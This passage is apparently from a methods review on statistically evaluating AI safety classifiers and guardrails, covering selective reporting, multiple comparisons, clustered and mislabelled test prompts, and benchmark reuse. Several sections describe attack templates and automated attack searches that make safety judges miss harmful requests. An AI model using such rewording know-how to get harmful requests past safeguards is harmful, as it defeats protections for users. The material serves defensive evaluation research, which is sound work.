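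Mixing the two rates also affects the study's conclusion about model size. LlamaGuard-3-1B had an accuracy of 59.9% and the larger LlamaGuard-3-8B had 48.4%, which Young describes as inverse scaling. But the smaller model blocked 36% of the harmless prompts and the larger one blocked 3%. When accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts is weighted equally, the models score 60.9% and 59.6%, so most of the gap may come from their different thresholds.

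Some of the results depend on how Young prompted the models. Across seven prompt templates, Qwen3Guard's accuracy stayed between 85.8% and 86.8%, while ShieldGemma-2B's ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. Nemotron-Safety-8B answered the request instead of classifying it in 13.6% of its responses, and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B did so in 11.1%. McNemar's test counts such a response only as a right or wrong decision, although a guardrail that writes harmful text is worse than one that lets a harmful request through.

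Young's most striking result is that Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. The new set was 93% harmful, compared with 62% of the public set, so the change in mix could explain part of any model's drop. The published totals show how large that part could be, and the ranges below allow for any number of the ten new harmless prompts having passed.

| Model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful caught, public | Harmful caught, new |
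|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Qwen3Guard caught far fewer of the new harmful prompts. LlamaGuard-3-8B caught about the same share of harmful prompts as before, so its 26-point drop in accuracy comes almost entirely from the different mix of prompts. Young calls Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B the best at generalising because its accuracy fell least, but LlamaGuard-3-8B was about as stable in the share of harmful prompts it caught.

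Qwen3Guard's 33.8% accuracy on the 145 new prompts has a standard error of about four percentage points, so its drop would remain significant after any correction for multiple comparisons. A correction can't explain the drop. The model may have seen the public prompts in training or learned their style. The new prompts may also be harder, since many of them present harmful requests as business or research questions, and Young notes that prompts written for the study may be biased towards attack styles that were expected to succeed. Meeting the Bonferroni threshold doesn't ensure that the ranking will hold when the prompts change. On the new prompts, WildGuard was right 41.5% of the time, compared with 33.8% for Qwen3Guard.

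## How do attack templates fixed in advance prevent selective reporting?

An attack template is a fixed pattern of rewording that a researcher applies to test items to see whether a safety classifier still catches them. Researchers usually measure its effect as the miss rate on the reworded items minus the miss rate on the originals. Templates are quick to write, so a researcher can try a dozen and report only the one that raised the miss rate most. A developer who wants a classifier to look robust can report only the one that raised it least. Fixing the template before the first run prevents both, because nobody can then choose a template based on its results.

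### Choices that can follow the results

A rewording test leaves at least five things to decide, and each decision can change the result:

- **Template:** one, several, or the most effective of several.
- **Test items:** all the harmful items, or only those that the classifier caught in their original wording.
- **Threshold:** the classifier's default, one that gives a chosen false-block rate, or one tuned on the test items.
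- **Classifiers:** every classifier tested, or the ones with the most striking results.
- **Measure:** the miss rate, the AUC or the average score.

With 12 templates, two sets of items, three thresholds and two measures, a researcher has 144 possible analyses for each classifier. Many of them overlap, so they are not 144 independent chances of a false finding.

### What the best of twelve templates shows by chance

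Suppose a benchmark has 35 harmful items, and a template with no overall effect changes the classifier's decision on about eight of them, sometimes correcting an error and sometimes causing one. For a single template, the change in miss rate is then zero on average, with a standard error of about √8/35, or 0.08.

The largest of 12 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean. If a researcher tries 12 templates that have no effect and reports the one with the largest measured increase, that increase will therefore average 1.63 × 0.08 = 0.13, where 0.08 is the standard deviation of each measurement.

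| Templates tried | Expected largest increase | Chance that at least one increase looks significant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 7% |
| 12 | 0.13 | 26% |
| 50 | 0.18 | 72% |

The last column counts increases above 1.96 standard errors. Reporting the least effective template instead gives an expected decrease of the same size, 0.13 for 12 templates.

Templates applied to the same items usually give correlated results, because any rewording can easily push an item that scores just above the threshold below it. If the estimates have a correlation of ρ, the expected maximum is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). If ρ = 0.5, the best of 12 templates would show an increase of about 0.09.

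With 140 harmful items, the standard error would be 0.04, and the best of 12 independent templates would show only 0.065 on average. The chance that at least one template looks significant would still be 26%.

### Three remedies

The simplest remedy is to fix one template in advance and report its result whatever it is. Each classifier then has only one estimate, which cannot be biased by choosing a template after seeing the results. The drawback is that the result applies only to that template.

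A researcher can also test all 12 templates and correct for all of them. Under Bonferroni, an increase then has to exceed 2.87 standard errors, or 0.23, instead of 0.16. The max-T threshold would be slightly lower if the templates are correlated. As with any family of tests, the count has to include templates dropped after a quick look.

The third remedy is to split the items at random, choose the template on one half and test it on the other. The test half played no part in the choice, so its estimate needs no correction for the 12 templates. The researcher can explore the first half freely, even writing new templates after reading the classifier's mistakes, without counting the attempts. The split has to be fixed in advance, because trying several splits would again allow selective reporting.

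The drawback is a smaller test. Suppose one of the 12 templates raises the miss rate by 0.30 and the others have no effect. The estimates are independent, and each has a standard error of 0.08 on the full set.

| Remedy | Chance of detecting the effective template |
|---|---|
| Fix that template in advance | 96% |
| Test all 12 with Bonferroni | 81% |
| Choose on one half, test on the other | 62% |

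The first row applies only if the researcher named the right template, which would happen one time in twelve if the choice were random. In the last row, the researcher picks the right template on the first half 82% of the time, and the second half then confirms it 76% of the time. Correction is better here because it uses all the items. Splitting makes more sense when the search is too open-ended for the researcher to count the comparisons.

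### The best of many classifiers

The same bias affects the top score on a leaderboard. *Inventing a coin-flip classifier* (Møllersen and Holsbø, 2023) illustrates it with classifiers that predict the toss of a fair coin, each with a true accuracy of 50%. A single classifier has a probability of 0.0002 of getting at least 18 of 20 tosses right. If 1,000 independent classifiers enter a competition, the probability that at least one does so is 0.18, and its developer might believe that the coin is predictable.

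Even if nobody cheats and each entrant submits only once, on a hidden test set, the winning score will be too high on average. Møllersen and Holsbø distinguish the expected performance of the best classifier from the best *observed* performance. The best observed performance is biased upward as an estimate of the best classifier's expected performance, so the winner's score tends to drop on a new sample.

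The bias is much smaller with a large test set. If 1,000 independent classifiers each have a true accuracy of 90% and the test has 3,000 items, the best score will be nearly 92% on average. Benchmarks of safety classifiers often have far fewer items. Suppose 23 classifiers, as many as Ray tested, all had the same true AUC, with standard errors of 0.05 and correlations of one half. The top AUC would then be about 0.07 too high on average. (Real classifiers do differ, which usually makes the exaggeration smaller.)

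A ranking can be right even when the top score is inflated. Møllersen and Holsbø describe a replication in which other researchers built new test sets for two well-known image benchmarks. Accuracy fell by around 10%, but the best models kept their order. Many of the models were similar to one another, which slows overfitting to the test set.

A confidence bound can account for selecting the best of many classifiers. If a single coin-flip classifier gets 18 of 20 right, the exact one-sided 95% lower bound for its accuracy is 0.72. A Bonferroni correction for 1,000 classifiers lowers the bound to 0.46, which is compatible with guessing.

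Rink and Brannath (2023), in *Post-Selection Confidence Bounds for Prediction Performance*, developed a less conservative bound. The usual advice is to choose one model on a validation set and evaluate only that model on fresh data. They instead let several promising models through to the evaluation and choose the winner there, then correct its bound for the choice:

1. Resample the evaluation items many times, and calculate every model's score on each resample.
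2. Replace each score with its percentile among that model's own resampled scores, so that the models are on a common scale.
3. Record the highest percentile in each resample. The 95% quantile of these maxima is the level that the winner has to meet, as in max-T.
4. Reweight the items to lower the winner's score until its observed score sits exactly at that level. The reweighted score is the lower bound.

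With ten independent models, the level in step 3 would be about 99.5% instead of 95%. If the models make similar mistakes, the level is lower and the bound is tighter.

The bounds are simultaneous, so the winner's bound is valid whatever rule picked the winner. The correction need not cover models the researcher dropped earlier, provided that decision used only other data. In simulations with 50 to 150 evaluation items, Rink and Brannath found that the bounds reached their stated coverage. With small samples, carrying several models forward also led to better final models than evaluating only one. The reweighting fails if a model gets every item right, because no set of weights can then lower its score. In that case, Rink and Brannath suggest an exact binomial bound for accuracy.

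### Ray's test with one template

Ray used the first remedy, a single template of 16 tokens (the word fragments that language models read) declared in advance. Ray added the template to all 35 harmful AgentDojo items and kept the threshold at 0.5. The test covered the 11 judges with complete scores on both versions of the items and gave simultaneous intervals for all 11 increases.

| Judge | Miss rate, original | Miss rate, reworded | Increase | Simultaneous 95% interval |
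|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro | 0.114 | 0.714 | 0.600 | 0.394 to 0.806 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.229 | 0.800 | 0.571 | 0.372 to 0.771 |
| Command A | 0.229 | 0.743 | 0.514 | 0.287 to 0.742 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.257 | 0.743 | 0.486 | 0.257 to 0.714 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.286 | 0.771 | 0.486 | 0.272 to 0.699 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.143 | 0.600 | 0.457 | 0.223 to 0.691 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.143 | 0.514 | 0.371 | 0.160 to 0.583 |
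| Mistral Large 3 | 0.286 | 0.486 | 0.200 | 0.027 to 0.373 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.114 | 0.200 | 0.086 | −0.079 to 0.251 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.257 | 0.143 | −0.114 | −0.286 to 0.057 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.286 | 0.143 | −0.143 | −0.298 to 0.012 |

The miss rate rose for eight judges, by 0.200 to 0.600, with intervals entirely above zero. Gemma-2-9B, the reference classifier in the AUC comparisons, missed 28 of the 35 items, up from 8. The intervals for the other three judges include zero, so the test is inconclusive for them.

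Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest judge in the AUC comparisons, looks fairly robust here. That may only reflect its operating point, because a judge that blocks nearly everything misses few attacks, reworded or not. The table would be easier to interpret if it included each judge's false-block rate at the same threshold.

For seven of the eight judges, the results hardly depend on whether the template was really fixed in advance. The widths of the intervals imply standard errors of roughly 0.06 to 0.08. Even at a standard error of 0.08, the best of 1,000 useless templates would show an increase of only about 0.26 on average, and the seven increases are all 0.371 or more. A template that a researcher picked because of a chance result with one judge would also be unlikely to have such a large effect on six others.

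By contrast, Mistral Large 3's increase of 0.200 is a little over three standard errors, which is enough for significance after correction for 11 comparisons. If the template had been chosen from the results as the best of 12, a Bonferroni correction for all 132 comparisons would have required about 3.6 standard errors. The finding for this judge therefore depends on the template having been fixed in advance.

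The simultaneous intervals also don't account for how 11 of the 23 judges ended up in the test. This omission is harmless if the missing scores were unrelated to the judges' performance.

Ray also reports a result for Claude Opus 4.5 that uses the best of several templates. It covers only the 25 harmful items that the judge had already flagged, with a threshold chosen on those same items. The miss rate rose by 0.28, or seven items, whereas the predeclared template had lowered it by 0.143 over all 35 harmful items.

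The difference in templates may explain part of the gap, but so may the choice of items. A classifier has no misses among items it has already flagged, so rewording those items can only add misses. Suppose the template with no overall effect in the earlier example makes the classifier miss four items it had caught and catch four it had missed. The miss rate over all 35 items doesn't change, but over the 25 items the classifier had caught, it rises by 4/25, or 0.16.

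The effect on flagged items can still be worth knowing, since an attacker needs to get those items past the filter. To measure it fairly, a researcher could apply a harmless rewording of the same length to the same items and compare the two increases. Ray calls the best-of-several result held-out, which would address the choice of template but not the choice of items. Ray seems right to treat that result as a secondary diagnostic that does not generalise the main finding.

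### How registration worked in three studies

Registering an analysis in advance doesn't stop researchers from changing their plans, but it lets readers see the changes.

Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, registered a pass mark for their own detector, which uses a language model's internal activations to judge whether a text complies with a written rule. They tested it in 20 domains, such as data protection and healthcare. To pass a domain, the detector needed a significantly higher AUC than the best of several trivial baselines, including text length, keywords and sentiment. The pass mark was 12 of the 20 domains, with a Benjamini-Hochberg correction across them.

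The detector passed 11. Its average AUC was 0.952, compared with 0.925 for the best baseline in each domain. The researchers state in their abstract that the detector did not meet the criterion.

An earlier count had given 13. A fault in the code had dropped the sentiment baseline, which was the strongest in 14 of the 20 domains. Another domain had passed because of a rounding error. Its adjusted p-value was 0.03 × 20/12, which is exactly 0.05, but the computer stored it as slightly less.

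That second correction shows how much detail a registration needs. The domain might have passed if the plan had required a p-value "at or below" the threshold, as the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure usually does, instead of "below" it. A different random seed could also have changed the verdict, because the p-values came from a bootstrap with 2,000 resamples, which gives a p-value of 0.03 a Monte Carlo error of about 0.004.

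The difference between 11 and 12 domains is therefore weak evidence about the detector. The registration also fixed the list of baselines. Otherwise, Sadhu and colleagues could have left out the sentiment baseline and reported a pass.

To check how well a detector could do through searching alone, they also put 200 random directions in the model's activations through the same search for the best settings as the real detector. On the main dataset, these random directions reached an average AUC of 0.714, so the detector's 0.952 should be compared with that figure, not with the 0.5 expected from random scores.

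Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested whether seven safeguards around a language model fail against the same attacks. Before the first run, they recorded their hypotheses, the families of comparisons and the primary pairs of safeguards in a document that is in their public repository, along with a dated amendment.

They list two departures from the plan. They added a pair of safeguards because one member of an original pair had let nothing through, so the correlation between their failures couldn't be measured. They also replaced the registered hypothesis, which was about whether the combined system refuses as many harmless requests as it would if the safeguards acted independently. They instead report the broader claim that these refusals are what limits how many safeguards a developer can stack.

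The first departure seems fairly harmless, because the original pair could not have settled the question. A plan could have included a substitute in advance. The second matters more, because a claim that researchers make after seeing the data has not passed a test it could have failed. Alotaibi and Ahmed label it as a different statement, so readers can discount it.

Two of the safeguards blocked nothing under attack on the main model, yet that pair had the highest correlation, 0.646. The researchers kept the pair in the analysis but advised giving it less weight, because they judged that removing a safeguard after seeing the result would be worse.

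Picking out that pair would have been misleading in any case. Two runs of the same attack with no safeguard had a correlation of 0.620. Five of the 21 pairs had higher correlations, but by at most 0.026, and the three estimates behind the 0.620 differed by up to 0.094. The correlation for the "most similar" pair therefore could not be distinguished from what the attack produces by succeeding on the same requests in both runs.

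Before attacking a second, more cautious model, Alotaibi and Ahmed predicted that most correlations would be impossible to measure because so few attacks would succeed. They report that the prediction was half right. One safeguard let almost nothing through, but the other six remained measurable and all 21 correlations could be calculated. Without a record of the prediction, they could easily have remembered predicting only the half that came true.

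In the third study, *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Singh (2026) tabulates the registered criteria with their outcomes, including every miss, but keeps the registered predictions and does not distribute the underlying records with the preprint, so readers have to trust that the table is complete.

Readers likewise need a dated public record to check whether the template and the items were "predeclared", meaning fixed before any results existed. Ray mentions that using all 35 items avoided an earlier analysis of flagged items, so at least one other analysis was under consideration at some point.

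A file in the researchers' own repository is weaker evidence of when a template was fixed than an entry in an independent registry, because the repository's owner can often alter the dates. A researcher who worries that developers will train their classifiers on a published template can instead register a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that changes if the text changes. The researcher can keep the template secret until the test is over, then publish it so that anyone can check that it matches the hash.

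### What a fixed template leaves unmeasured

Real attackers can try many templates, keep what works and adapt to the filter, so the miss rate under one fixed template is usually lower than what they could achieve. Ray says that the template test estimates the effect of one rewording at one threshold, and that such attacks give only a lower limit on the worst case.

Alotaibi and Ahmed show how far a result can depend on the attack. They used two kinds of automated search for attacks. With a guard model as the only safeguard, 3% of attempts succeeded under the first search and 19% under the second, although the second tried only about a thirtieth as many candidate prompts. With a system prompt that encourages refusals instead, the success rate fell from 75% to 7%. The smaller search budget may explain that fall, but it cannot explain why the guard model did worse. A study that had registered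 only the first search would have avoided selective reporting but still made the guard model look much safer than it is.

A researcher who wants to know the worst case therefore has good reason to look for the most effective template. But the highest observed miss rate tends to exaggerate the winning template's effect, and the search may have missed a better one. Splitting the items solves the first problem. The researcher can search as hard as an attacker would on one half, then measure the winning template once on the other half. The lower confidence limit from that second half is a valid lower limit on what an attacker could achieve on such items. Testing more templates can't give an upper limit, because an untested one might work better.

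## What happens when test prompts are few, related or doubtfully labelled?

Holm and max-T adjust for the number of comparisons, but they rely on the calculated standard errors being right. Suppose 22 classifiers all perform the same as the reference, and the true standard errors are 1.92 times the calculated ones. A single test at the 5% level would then give a false positive 31% of the time. If the shared reference gives the comparisons correlations of one half, the chance of at least one false positive after a Bonferroni or Holm correction would be about 73% instead of 5% or less. Rewording a benchmark's prompts and counting each version as a new item can be enough to understate the standard errors by this much.

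### Ten rewrites of one request

Suppose a benchmark contains 50 harmful requests, each written in ten ways. It has 500 items, but a classifier that misses one version of a request will probably miss some of the others too. The ten versions of each request form a cluster, a group of test items that share a source.

For an average, such as a miss rate, clusters of *k* items multiply the variance by the design effect,

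1 + (*k* − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. With *k* = 10 and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 3.7. The 500 items carry as much information as 500/3.7, or about 135, independent ones, and the standard error is √3.7 = 1.92 times what the usual formula gives.

Writing more versions of each request hardly helps, whereas adding new requests would help much more. With 100 versions of each request, the benchmark would have 5,000 items but only as much information as 163 independent ones, and no number of versions could raise that above 167.

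A correlation of 0.3 is realistic. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* calculated the correlation between a model's scores for cases from the same situation, such as one request shown with several images, after removing the effect of the label. The median across 14 models ranged from 0.26 to 0.55 on six benchmarks. If scores for ten rewrites of each request were that correlated, 500 items would be worth between 84 and 150 independent ones.

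When a study compares two classifiers, ρ is the correlation of the *differences* between their results. If both classifiers miss every version of the same requests, those misses cancel. The design effect is large when one classifier handles a particular request much better than the other, however the request is worded.

### DeLong's method with clusters

The design effect formula is for an average, but an AUC compares two groups of items, and one cluster can contribute to both. Some benchmarks, for example, include a harmless version of each harmful request. *Evaluation of Risk Prediction with Hierarchical Data* notes that DeLong's method is appropriate only for independent observations, and that Obuchowski extended it to clustered data. (A later method by Rosner, Qiu and Lee is an alternative.)

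Obuchowski's extension, published in 1997, keeps DeLong's item shares but adds them up within clusters before calculating a variance. For two classifiers with an AUC difference *D*, it works as follows:

1. For each item, subtract classifier B's share from A's, then subtract *D*.
2. For each cluster, add these values over its harmful items to get *a*, and over its harmless items to get *b*.
3. Calculate *a*/*H* + *b*/*N* for each cluster, square it, and add up the squares.

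The sum is approximately the variance of *D*. The full formula also includes small corrections for the number of clusters. If every cluster contains a single item, the result is DeLong's variance.

The earlier worked example had three harmful and three harmless prompts, with an AUC difference of 0.222 and a standard error of 0.248. If each harmless prompt were a rewrite of the same-numbered harmful prompt, the standard error would rise to 0.294.

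Clusters can also make the standard error smaller. VSCBench, one of the six benchmarks, shows each request with three safe and three unsafe images. If the request's wording leads a model to score all six high, the unsafe images rank better and the safe ones rank worse, and the two effects largely cancel in the AUC. By a rough calculation using the benchmark's median correlation of 0.47, the true standard error of a single AUC is about 27% below DeLong's estimate. Ignoring these clusters would therefore make tests miss real differences rather than find false ones.

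### Resampling whole sources

Resampling can handle clusters without a special formula, and it also works for miss rates and other measures. *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation*, which concerns repeated blood tests on the same pigs, warns that an ordinary bootstrap ignores the correlation between observations and can give AUC intervals without the stated coverage. A cluster bootstrap avoids this by drawing sources instead of items:

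1. Draw as many source requests as the benchmark has, with replacement.
2. For each drawn request, keep all its versions, with their labels and the scores from every classifier.
3. Recalculate every AUC and every contrast.
4. Repeat thousands of times.

The recalculated contrasts give the standard errors and the max-T multiplier, as in the ordinary bootstrap.

A cluster permutation test gives p-values for Holm's procedure. For each source, the test swaps the two classifiers' results with probability one half, always swapping all versions of that source together. The p-value is the proportion of these permutations that give a difference at least as large as the observed one. With *C* sources, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2^*C*, so a family of 22 comparisons needs at least ten sources for any difference to meet Holm's first threshold. Arawjo's warning about bootstrapping fewer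 than 100 items applies to the 50 sources, because the sources are the independent units.

In *Guarding with Judgment*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) evaluated JudiAct, a guardrail model for text and images that chooses whether to allow a request, add a warning, ask for more information or refuse. Their own test set has 2,371 requests from 1,759 sources and 2,903 draft answers from 1,730 sources. They resampled whole sources in 10,000 bootstrap draws, ran permutation tests at the source level and applied a Holm correction. Sources averaged fewer than two items each, so clustering probably changed the standard errors only slightly, unless a few sources were very large.

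They also compared JudiAct with other guardrails by the average score of the answers that users would receive on nine public benchmarks.

| Where the guardrail works | Strongest other guardrail | JudiAct's gain in percentage points (95% interval) | Holm-adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer is written | GuardReasoner-VL-Eco-3B | 1.49 (0.66 to 2.38) | 0.0008 |
| After the answer is written | GuardReasoner-Omni-7B | 0.81 (0.14 to 1.60) | 0.0533 |

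The first gain is significant. Picking the strongest competitor from the results makes the comparison harder for JudiAct, because the top score tends to overstate that competitor's true performance.

In the second row, the interval excludes zero but the p-value is above 0.05. The two disagree because the interval comes from a bootstrap and the p-value from a permutation test. The Holm correction is not the cause, because it leaves the largest p-value in a family unchanged, and 0.0533 is the largest of the four that He and colleagues report for these benchmarks. They emphasise that the interval is "strictly positive".

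### When harmful prompts are scarce

When harmful items are scarce, most of DeLong's variance comes from the term for those items, which adding harmless items cannot reduce. The following standard errors are for a single AUC of 0.80, assuming normally distributed scores with the same spread in both groups.

| Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 97 | 0.043 |
| 35 | 970 | 0.037 |
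| 70 | 97 | 0.034 |
| 66 | 66 | 0.038 |

The first row has the same numbers of items as Ray's benchmark. Adding 873 harmless prompts would reduce the standard error by 13%, while adding just 35 harmful ones would reduce it by 20%. (Estimating a low false-block rate is a different matter and does require many harmless prompts.)

A scarce class also limits the precision of He and colleagues' scores for draft answers. The scores are macro-F1, which weights the four actions equally, but only 132 of the 2,903 answers are labelled "review".

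DeLong's intervals are also less reliable when there are few harmful prompts, especially if the AUC is close to 1. Their coverage is easy to calculate in the extreme case where a classifier ranks some harmful prompts below every harmless one and the rest above. The true AUC is then the share of harmful prompts ranked above the harmless ones, and the number ranked below them in a sample follows a binomial distribution.

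| True AUC | Coverage with 35 harmful prompts | Coverage with 100 harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 87% | 93% |
| 0.98 | 51% | 87% |

All four intervals are supposed to have 95% coverage. With a true AUC of 0.98 and 35 harmful prompts, nearly half the samples contain no badly ranked prompt, so the interval has no width and excludes the true value. Adding harmless prompts would not help. Real scores are usually less extreme, so coverage should usually be better. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, with AUCs of about 0.86, DeLong's test for a difference was accurate with 50 items of each kind.

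Calculating the interval on the logit scale often helps. The researcher computes

log(AUC / (1 − AUC)) ± 1.96 × SE / (AUC × (1 − AUC))

and converts the two ends back to AUCs. If one of 35 harmful prompts is badly ranked, the ordinary interval runs from 0.915 to 1.027 and the logit interval from 0.819 to 0.996. In the top left cell of the table, this raises coverage from 87% to 95%. It still fails when the observed AUC is exactly 1.

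### Wrong labels

A larger benchmark gives narrower confidence intervals, but if the labels are wrong, the intervals narrow around the wrong value. How much this matters depends on whether the label errors are related to the classifiers' errors.

Suppose a share *e*₁ of the items labelled harmful are really harmless, a share *e*₀ of those labelled harmless are really harmful, and the errors are random. Then

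measured AUC − 0.5 = (1 − *e*₁ − *e*₀) × (true AUC − 0.5).

With 5% labelling errors of each kind, a true difference of 0.06 between two classifiers shrinks to 0.054. The better classifier still tends to score higher, but the study needs roughly 23% more items to detect the difference.

Errors that a classifier shares with the labels are worse. Suppose a benchmark labels 100 prompts as harmful, but ten of them are harmless requests that sound dangerous. Classifier A was trained on labels from the same annotators and blocks all ten, while B correctly passes them. Both catch the same 80 of the 90 truly harmful prompts. On the benchmark, A therefore appears to catch 90% and B 80%, and even the exact McNemar test gives p = 0.002. The whole difference comes from the ten harmless prompts that A wrongly blocks.

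Checking labels with language models can miss such errors if the models make them too. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu had two language models from different companies relabel 150 items without seeing the original labels. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.89 between one model and the original labels and 0.87 for the other. Half the items were labelled harmful, so the first model disagreed with about eight labels and the second with about ten. The models agreed with each other slightly more (kappa 0.92), which could mean that some labels are wrong or that both models make the same mistakes.

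He and colleagues had two human annotators label each item. The annotators initially agreed on 85.5% of 27,819 labels. Only 82 of their 4,032 disagreements were between allowing and refusing, and the most common disagreement was between allowing and warning. Other annotators settled the disputed cases by vote.

The comparison on public benchmarks relies more on a language model. Qwen3-VL-32B judged the answers on most of the nine benchmarks. A smaller model from the same family wrote those answers, and JudiAct is built on that smaller model. Human reviewers agreed with the judge on 80% to 92% of a sample of 150 answers, depending on the benchmark and the question. The published agreement rates are not broken down by guardrail, so it is impossible to tell from them whether the judge's mistakes favour JudiAct. If the mistakes do favour it, all 10,000 bootstrap draws contain the same bias.

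A correct label can also be predictable from something unrelated to safety. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* examined benchmarks that test whether models can tell if an activity is safe in the pictured situation. On the chat part of MSSBench, a rule that labelled an image "unsafe" whenever its longest side exceeded 640 pixels was right 82.3% of the time. Of seven commercial models, only Claude Opus 5.5 clearly did better. The safe photographs came from an existing image collection and the unsafe ones from the web, where images tended to be larger.

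The models may not have used this clue. When the researchers gave all the images the same dimensions, the AUCs of the two best-ranked open models fell by only 0.013 and 0.006. But a classifier trained on similar data could learn to use image size, and no confidence interval would show that it had.

The researchers also released a corrected set of 88 pairs on which the size rule is right only half the time. The ranking of 14 open models on this set correlated at 0.71 with their ranking on the full benchmark. Some of the change in ranking may be due to chance, because 88 pairs are too few to separate similar models. Among the commercial models, second and fourth place on the corrected set are 2.3 percentage points apart, and the researchers say the set cannot distinguish models that differ by up to 4.5 points.

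The audit provides better evidence about such clues than about whether the labels are right, since one annotator rechecked only 20 MSSBench labels. Even if all 20 had been correct, an error rate of up to 14% would have remained plausible.

### Repeated runs and reused test sets

The standard errors so far describe how results would vary with a different sample of prompts. Results can also vary between runs of the same model, and adding prompts does not remove variation that affects a whole run.

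For a fixed model that always picks its most probable answer, variation across random seeds is often negligible. Hu ran five models on five benchmarks with three seeds each. The standard deviation of the error rates across seeds was never above 1.2 percentage points and was usually zero. By comparison, the sampling error for a miss rate of 20% on 100 harmful prompts is about four percentage points.

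Changing the prompt had a larger effect. Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" in 12 combinations of model and benchmark. In four, the model switched between mostly flagging harmless content and mostly missing harmful content. One of the two affected models was Gemma-2-9B, the reference classifier in Ray's study.

Training a model again can also change its results. He and colleagues trained JudiAct with a single random seed and state that their intervals do not cover variation between training runs. The gain of 1.49 points has a standard error of about 0.44, so it is 3.4 standard errors from zero. If JudiAct's score varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the combined standard error would be 0.67 and the gain would be 2.2 standard errors from zero. This variation matters for a claim that the training method is better, but not for a claim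 about the one trained model that a company would deploy.

Reusing a public test set causes bias as well as variation. Suppose a developer tries 20 new versions of a filter that have the same true AUC as the old one, and keeps whichever scores best on a public benchmark. If each AUC has a standard error of 0.03 and their correlations are 0.9, the winner will appear to beat the old version by about 0.018 on average. The winner's apparent improvement would be significant under DeLong's test about 21% of the time.

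Rink and Brannath's bounds can correct for this if the analysis includes all 20 versions. Their method resamples individual items, however, so a benchmark with rewrites would need a variant that resamples sources. Nobody can make this correction for a benchmark that many developers have used for years, because nobody knows how many versions they tried.

Developers can also train on the test prompts or close variants of them. Two of the guardrail models in Hu's study were trained on data that overlapped with the benchmarks sharing their names, so Hu reports those results separately. He and colleagues kept all items from one source in the same data split, so that no model was trained on one version of a request and tested on another. They also checked for overlap with nine public benchmarks and found no exact copies of training prompts, but they could not rule out that the underlying model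 had already been trained on the benchmarks.

Fresh prompts are the best check, and they can change a result substantially. Qwen3Guard's accuracy, for example, fell sharply on Young's new prompts. Fresh prompts need to come from new source requests, because rewrites of public prompts belong to the same clusters as the originals, and a model that has learned the originals has an advantage on the rewrites too.
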